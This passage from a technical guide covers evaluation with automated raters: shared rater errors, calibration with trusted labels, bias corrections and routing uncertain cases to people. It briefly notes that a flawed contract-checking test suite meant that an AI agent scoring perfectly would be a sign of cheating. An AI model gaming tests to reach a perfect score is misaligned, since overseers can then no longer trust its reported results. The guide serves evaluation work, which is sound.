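Suppose two raters' errors have a true covariance of 0.3, and each anchor's error has a variance of 0.5. Using the same anchor for both raters gives an estimated covariance of 0.8, which greatly exaggerates their shared error. The estimate is the correct 0.3 when each rater has a separate anchor.

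The shop could use a check against the carrier's records as one anchor and customers' later ratings as the other. Two language models would be poor anchors because they might share errors with each other and with the panel. They might also barely measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab tried two models as anchors, and the models' scores on open-ended questions had a correlation of −0.21.

The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it to derive a formal guarantee on the harm from selection, then tested it on the maths problems, where exact answers supplied one of the anchors. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance they wanted to measure was around 0.02, so the guarantee held but ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs. Most teams are better off collecting a small set of trusted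 labels and calibrating the raters against it.

### A claim and its opposite

A tester can detect some shared errors without labels or anchors if they know how the right answers to two questions are related. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If two raters each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, and the tester doesn't need to know which it is. This is a metamorphic relation applied to the raters instead of the system under test.

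In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two raters judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Both raters accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those they both also accept the true one. A tester can count these six without doing any arithmetic and conclude that the raters share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

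In the other four pairs, both raters accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent but wrong. No further analysis of the verdicts can find these errors, because the tester would see the same verdicts if "larger" were true. The only certain upper limit on the share of such errors is the share of pairs on which both raters accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

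Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. The floor also tends to be lowest for the most consistent raters. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, shared fewer errors than the models' answers did. But on those datasets, both probes had reversed the whole pair in 23% to 73% of their shared errors, so the check could not detect those errors.

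The claims have to be true opposites. The shop could ask whether a reply follows the returns policy and, separately, whether it breaks the policy. If the reply follows one clause and breaks another, a rater might reasonably answer yes to both, and the floor would then include an error that no rater made.

Choosing raters from different model families helped very little. For one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason is that correlation is only part of what produces a shared error. If two raters accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

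$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two raters that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 9.8% of them if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each rater's error rate falls to 15%, they will both accept 6.8%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a change of supplier. Individual pairs of models varied from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much better than going by the companies' names.

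Raters' confidence can help a tester decide which of the claims they agree on to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had both accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. In the least certain tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% overall. Ranking the claims required no labels, although training the probes did.

### Evidence, substitute or filter

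The case for replacing people with automated raters is strongest when the aim is to rank systems that differ a lot. In the EuroExec study, the automated rater ranked all six models in the same order as the experts. The case is much weaker when an output has to meet a fixed standard, because the same rater's average scores were off by up to 0.4 points. It is also much weaker when the standard itself is disputed, as in the Thai exam. A team that used only automated raters would have no way to discover these problems.

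An automated rater has a lower standard to meet if it is used as one more reviewer on the panel. It has to flag faulty outputs more often than good ones and make at least some mistakes that the other reviewers don't. If the panel already consists of language models, another model may add very little, since Kohli's nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A rater that receives the carrier's log when the others see only the reply is likely to add more.

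*A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* recommends having automated witnesses do most of the checking and a person break ties. Its reason is that people, even if no more accurate, are "differently wrong", whereas another automated rater may share the blind spots that caused the tie.

Suppose the shop uses two automated raters that make errors, including shared ones, at the same rates as the two reviewers who trained together. Their verdicts on 1,000 replies are as follows.

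| | Faulty replies | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 134 | 32 |
| They disagree | 52 | 96 |
| Both pass | 14 | 672 |

A person reads the 148 replies (15% of the total) on which the raters disagree. If this person is as accurate as each rater but errs independently of them, the shop catches 176 faults with 42 false alarms. One rater alone would catch 160 with 80 false alarms.

But the 14 faulty replies that both raters pass never reach the person who breaks ties. According to the blog post, the most dangerous bug is one that nobody disagrees about. To catch any of these, the person also has to check some replies on which the raters agree. A random 100 of the 686 joint passes would contain about two faulty replies, which is enough to show that such faults exist but not to remove many of them.

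The person's errors also have to stay different from the raters'. When people disagreed with GPT-4 and Zheng and colleagues then showed them its reasoning, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some of these changes were surely improvements, but a tie-breaker who reads the raters' reasons first may repeat their mistakes. The tie-breaker also doesn't have to be a person, as long as its errors differ from the raters'. If two raters disagree about where a parcel is, a script that looks it up in the carrier's records is a better tie-breaker than a tired employee.

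Mughal and Bilal checked a filter this way in their own review. Claude Opus 4.8 read the titles and abstracts of 2,245 papers and kept 178, including any it was unsure about. Two researchers, who couldn't see the model's verdicts or each other's, then screened all 178 along with 207 of the 2,067 papers it had rejected. They kept 114 of the 178 and one of the 207. Mughal and Bilal report that the model found 99.1% of the relevant papers, but this counts only misses found in the tenth of its rejections that the researchers screened. If the other rejections contained misses at the same rate, the model missed about ten relevant papers in all and found roughly 92%.

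## Calibrating a panel with a small set of trusted labels

The shop can't detect an error that all its raters share from their scores alone, so it needs anchor labels, a small set of trusted verdicts from outside the panel. Suppose an automated rater has judged all 10,000 replies that the assistant sent last month, and an experienced employee has time to check 200 of them against the returns policy and the carrier's records. How much the shop can learn about the other 9,800 replies depends largely on how it chooses the 200.

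### Drawing the sample

The safest method is to have a computer pick 200 replies at random, giving every reply the same chance. The sample will then contain each kind of rater error in roughly the same proportion as the full batch, even kinds nobody has thought of. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the main methods for correcting a model's labels are valid because of how the tester drew the sample, not because of assumptions about how the model errs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested this in simulations, and random human checks kept the results valid even when every judge responded the wrong way round to the same 8% of items.

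Labeling only the replies that raters dispute biases the estimates of their accuracy. For example, the two automated raters with shared errors disagree on 148 of every 1,000 replies, of which 52 are faulty and 96 are good. Exactly one rater flags each disputed reply, so if an employee labels only those 148, the raters' average detection rate and average false-alarm rate in the sample must both be 50%. The true rates are 80% and 10%.

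Assuming that the raters are right whenever they agree makes them look more accurate than they are. The 14 faulty replies that both passed count as good, and the 32 good replies that both flagged count as faulty. The raters then seem to catch 88% of faults with 6% false alarms.

A tester can still check some replies more often than others, as long as every reply has a known chance of selection. A checked reply that had a one-in-ten chance of selection then counts as ten replies in the calculation. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, uses such weights to avoid biasing the result when labels are concentrated on items where the model is unsure.

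The gain from choosing which replies to label can be small. With 200 labels for the 1,000 replies above, giving every reply an equal chance of being labelled leads to a typical error of 1.8 percentage points in the estimated fault rate. Sampling disputed replies twice as often as the others reduces this to 1.7. Labelling all 148 disputed replies and only 52 of the others raises it to 2.7, because each mistake among the 52 then counts about 16 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) adjusts a sampling rule so that it is never less precise than equal chances. Careful selection helps more in other settings. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, tried seven selection methods and measured a rater's agreement with people up to 41% more precisely than with random samples.

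### Correcting the flag rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978. A rater with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$ flags a share $q = f + (d-f)\,p$ of outputs when a share $p$ is faulty. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

For the shop's rater, $q$ is 24%, $d$ is 80% and $f$ is 10%, so the fault rate is $0.14/0.70 = 20\%$. If the detection rate $d$ is really 70% and $q$ is still 24%, the fault rate is $0.14/0.60 = 23\%$.

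When faults are rare, the corrected fault rate depends heavily on the estimated false-alarm rate. The improved assistant, with 2% of its replies faulty, has a flag rate of 11.4%. If the shop estimates the false-alarm rate at 9% instead of 10%, the corrected fault rate is 3.4%, while an estimate of 11% gives 0.6%. An estimate above 11.4% would make the corrected rate negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the judge's error rates rested on only three labels, three of four corrected figures fell below zero. The correction also fails if the rater never flags anything, because no formula can recover the number of faults from a flag rate of zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), people confirmed 23 defects in a batch where an automated judge had flagged none.

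Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. In one of their examples, a judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human labels. They suggest starting with about ten labels each for correct and incorrect answers, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most.

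### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses the labels only to estimate the rater's error rates, although a random sample also gives a direct estimate of the fault rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels in both ways. The tester averages the rater's verdicts over the whole batch, measures their bias on the labelled sample, and subtracts that bias from the average.

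Suppose the random sample of 200 includes 46 faulty replies, or 23%, when the true rate is 20%. The rater flags 52 of the 200, or 26%, so its bias appears to be three points. Subtracting that from the 24% flag rate in the whole batch gives 21%, which is closer to the true rate than the 23% from the labels alone. The rater flagged a larger share of the sample than of the batch, which suggests that the sample contained unusually many faults.

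A refinement gives the rater less weight if it is less informative. If $\bar y$ is the share of faulty replies in the sample, and $\bar v_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{all}}$ are the rater's flag rates in the sample and the batch, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar v_{\text{all}} - \bar v_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 leaves the rater out. The best value for the shop's rater is about 0.61.

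The benefit depends on $r$, the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the truth. Its square is the share of the variation in true status that the verdicts explain. With unlimited cheap verdicts, the tester knows that part exactly and needs the labels only for the rest, so each label is worth $1/(1-r^2)$ labels. For the shop's rater,

$$r^2 = \frac{(d-f)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)} = \frac{0.49 \times 0.16}{0.24 \times 0.76} = 0.43$$

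and 200 labels do the work of about 350.

| Method, using 200 random labels | Typical error in the fault rate | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 3.3 points | 150 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 2.4 points | 270 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.1 points | 350 |
| The same, with three independent raters voting | 1.4 points | Nearly 800 |

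Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse here than using the trusted labels alone, and would do better only if $r^2$ were above one half. The last row shows the best case for a panel. If the panel were three copies of one model that always agreed, the figure would stay at 350.

### Reusing labels for another system

One advantage of the older formula is that the labels needn't come from the system under test. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the proportion of correct outputs changes, provided the rater's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. A team could then calibrate a rater once and use it on many systems.

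*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this problem. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a $d - f$ of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

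| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong answer much worse, because dividing by a small $d - f$ magnifies any mismatch between the systems. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but exaggerated the lead, so no method was reliable with a judge this poor. Fiedler recommends measuring $d - f$ separately for each system before sharing error rates, and making a weaker claim if the values differ.

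Calibration assumes that a correction estimated on the labeled items also holds for the rest, which is easy to overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers calibrated GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers, a type that the 164 didn't include. The researchers call the transfer "plausible but untested".

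### Why a rater may save no more than half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The result covers random samples and yes-or-no verdicts.

Their proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. A short argument then shows that $r^2$ can't exceed one half.

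Suppose the rater errs at least as often as the system does, but is right at least half the time. The rater's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the system's faulty outputs are the rater's misses plus its catches. Misses count toward both totals, so there are at least as many false alarms as catches, and at most half of the flagged outputs are faulty. The rater is therefore right about at most half of the outputs it flags. To be right at least half the time overall, it must be right about at least half of the outputs it passes, so at most half of those are faulty too.

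In a group of outputs where a share $x$ is faulty, the variance of the true status is $x(1-x)$, which is at least $x/2$ when $x$ is at most one half. The average of $x$ over the flagged and passed groups is the overall fault rate $p$. If $x$ is at most one half in both groups, the variance that remains once the tester knows the verdicts is therefore at least $p/2$. The variance before was $p(1-p)$, which is less than $p$, so the verdicts leave at least half of it unexplained.

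The bound doesn't apply to the shop's example because the rater is wrong on 12% of replies and the assistant on 20%. Three independent raters voting are wrong on only 4%, so they can make each label worth four. Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit for judges that make fewer errors than the system. A judge that makes $\epsilon$ times as many errors as the system can make a label worth at most $2/\epsilon$.

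Automated raters save fewer labels as the assistant improves and its faults become harder to find. Once only 2% of the assistant's replies are faulty, the rater's 10% false-alarm rate alone makes the rater less accurate than the assistant. The same 200 labels are then equivalent to 221 with one rater and about 300 with three.

Dorner and colleagues measured how far real judges could reduce the number of trusted labels needed. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, judges cut the number by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbots and expert opinions served as the trusted labels, the reduction was always less than half. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its single answers helped a little. They also checked each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge was much better at some. When Claude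 judged GPT-4, the reduction was more than half in only six subjects.

The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them. It does assume that the judge is no more accurate than the system. This is its weak point, as Dorner and colleagues acknowledge, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than producing one. For example, a script that reads the carrier's log can judge a parcel's location almost perfectly, even though it couldn't write a reply. On tasks like that, the savings in trusted labels can be much larger.

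### High agreement and wrong rankings

A rater that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can be wrong in different directions for different systems. Suppose 20% of version A's replies and 15% of version B's are faulty, and the rater makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 replies from each. If the mistakes are all misses for A and all false alarms for B, the rater flags 10% of A's replies and 25% of B's, which makes the better version look far worse. When only the 90% agreement is known, the flag rates must differ by more than 20 points to guarantee the right order.

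Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking of models. This happens on yes-or-no questions when every model gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer contradicts the judge and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. They produced a similar reversal by using GPT-4's answers to MMLU, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key for Claude and invented models that improved on it. An answer key that was only 60% accurate but wrong at random left the ranking nearly intact.

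### Using rough limits on the error rates

Sometimes a tester knows only roughly how good a rater is. If the shop is sure that the rater's detection rate is between 70% and 90% and the false-alarm rate is between 5% and 10%, a 24% flag rate means that between 17.5% and 29% of replies are faulty, which may be precise enough for a decision.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use the labelled sample to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's two error rates. They then search for the fault rate that best explains all the labels and verdicts while keeping both error rates within those ranges. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains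 when labels were scarce.

If a fixed range excludes the true error rate, the estimate will be biased, and collecting more data won't correct it. The formulas also show that when 2% of outputs are faulty, the range for the false-alarm rate needs more care than the range for the detection rate, because an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate 49 times as much.

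A release decision depends only on whether the fault rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the permitted fault rate into a permitted flag rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in the rater's error rates. If the shop will release a version only when fewer than 15% of its replies are faulty, the permitted flag rate is $0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.15 = 20.5\%$. With 200 labels and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a bad version, the allowance for uncertainty lowers this to about 16.6%. A version with 10% faulty replies has a flag rate of 17%, so it narrowly fails.

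A direct test using the labels alone would have approved it, because 20 faulty replies in 200 is 10%, and that test allows about 11%. Feng and colleagues derive how good a rater must be for their method to beat the direct test, and this rater isn't good enough. They defend the method partly as a way to diagnose a rater, which is fair, but the shop should compare it with the direct test before paying for the extra verdicts.

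### Sending uncertain cases to people

The methods so far estimate an overall rate, but the shop also has to decide about individual replies. It could accept the rater's confident verdicts and send the rest to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) choose the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a promised rate.

The tester starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the accepted verdicts contradict human labels. The tester then lowers the threshold step by step, stopping before the highest plausible disagreement rate exceeds the target. If the target is 10% disagreement and the tester accepts a 10% risk that the true rate is higher, 200 accepted verdicts may include at most 14 disagreements, or 7%.

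Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues measure it indirectly. They show the judge a few choices by one human annotator and ask it to judge a new case, then repeat this with examples from other annotators. If the resulting judgments differ, confidence is low. For GPT-4, this method halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement. If a cheap model's confidence is too low, the case goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

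The method was tested on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement. The thresholds were set using 500 human labels, and the test was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Rule | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 verdict | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models in sequence, with a safety margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |

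The margin barely reduced coverage, and cheaper models settled more than half of the accepted pairs. But 44% of the pairs got no verdict, and a team would still need people to judge them.

The method assumes that disagreement with people becomes less likely as confidence rises. This isn't always true, so *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a separate confidence estimator instead. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge produce a shortlist before it may choose a single answer.

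For the shop, the main weakness is that a guarantee of average agreement gives little protection against rare faults, because a rater that passes every reply can still meet it. The shop should separately limit the share of faulty replies that the rater passes. Dorner and colleagues add that comparisons between systems on the accepted cases can be biased if one system produces more uncertain cases than another.

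### When the anchor labels are wrong

Trusted labels also come from fallible sources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking project in which a software error corrupted trusted labels. The program that imported human feedback recorded "no violation" whenever a particular phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation in a comment. An AI agent correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm. Another test case required the agent to treat a full stop as a fatal violation. An agent that read the contract honestly would fail that test, so a perfect score on the test suite would have been a sign of cheating.

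Even without such accidents, the choice of labeller can change the result. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used Rogan and Gladen's formula to estimate what share of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency were educational. The estimate was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the truth, 24.0% with the other's, and 19.5% with the final reference labels. A confidence interval based on any one set wouldn't reveal this variation, because it is calculated as if the labels were right.

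If the labeller's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Suppose the shop's employee catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. When 20% of replies are faulty, she flags 20.6% of all replies, and Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects this to 20%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the automated rater's error rates in the same way. This works only if the person and the rater err independently.

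Errors that the rater and the employee share are worse. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 replies are faulty but so soothing that both pass them, and that the employee makes no other mistakes. Measured against her labels, the rater catches 160 of 170 faults, or 94%, and the corrected fault rate is 17%. The true figures are 80% and 20%, and collecting more of her labels wouldn't correct the estimates.

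*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows labellers to share errors if the tester has measured the cause, such as the length of a text. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, goes further than the two-anchor correction by estimating how far each anchor shares the judges' errors. The method requires at least two judges and two anchors, and assumes that a single common factor causes all the shared errors. Sunkavalli tested that assumption on a panel of people and a panel of models from six providers. It failed on both, so the method has not yet been shown to suit any real panel.

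Statistics alone therefore cannot end the regress, and the shop has to judge its anchor labels by how people produced them. A label based on the carrier's log or a call to the warehouse deserves more trust than one based on an impression of the reply. It also matters that labellers don't see the rater's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls labels towards it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that when people label with AI help, the quality of their labels depends on whether they have a reason to work hard, and proposes tying pay to random audits. For cases that remain in dispute, it helps to have labellers record their reasons and to have someone adjudicate.

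Small errors in the anchors matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of replies are faulty, and the employee catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. She will report a fault rate of 3.9%, almost double the true rate. In a sample of 200 that is only about eight flags, few enough for the shop to have someone else investigate each one from the original records. This second check won't find the faults she missed, but those are only 0.1% of all replies.
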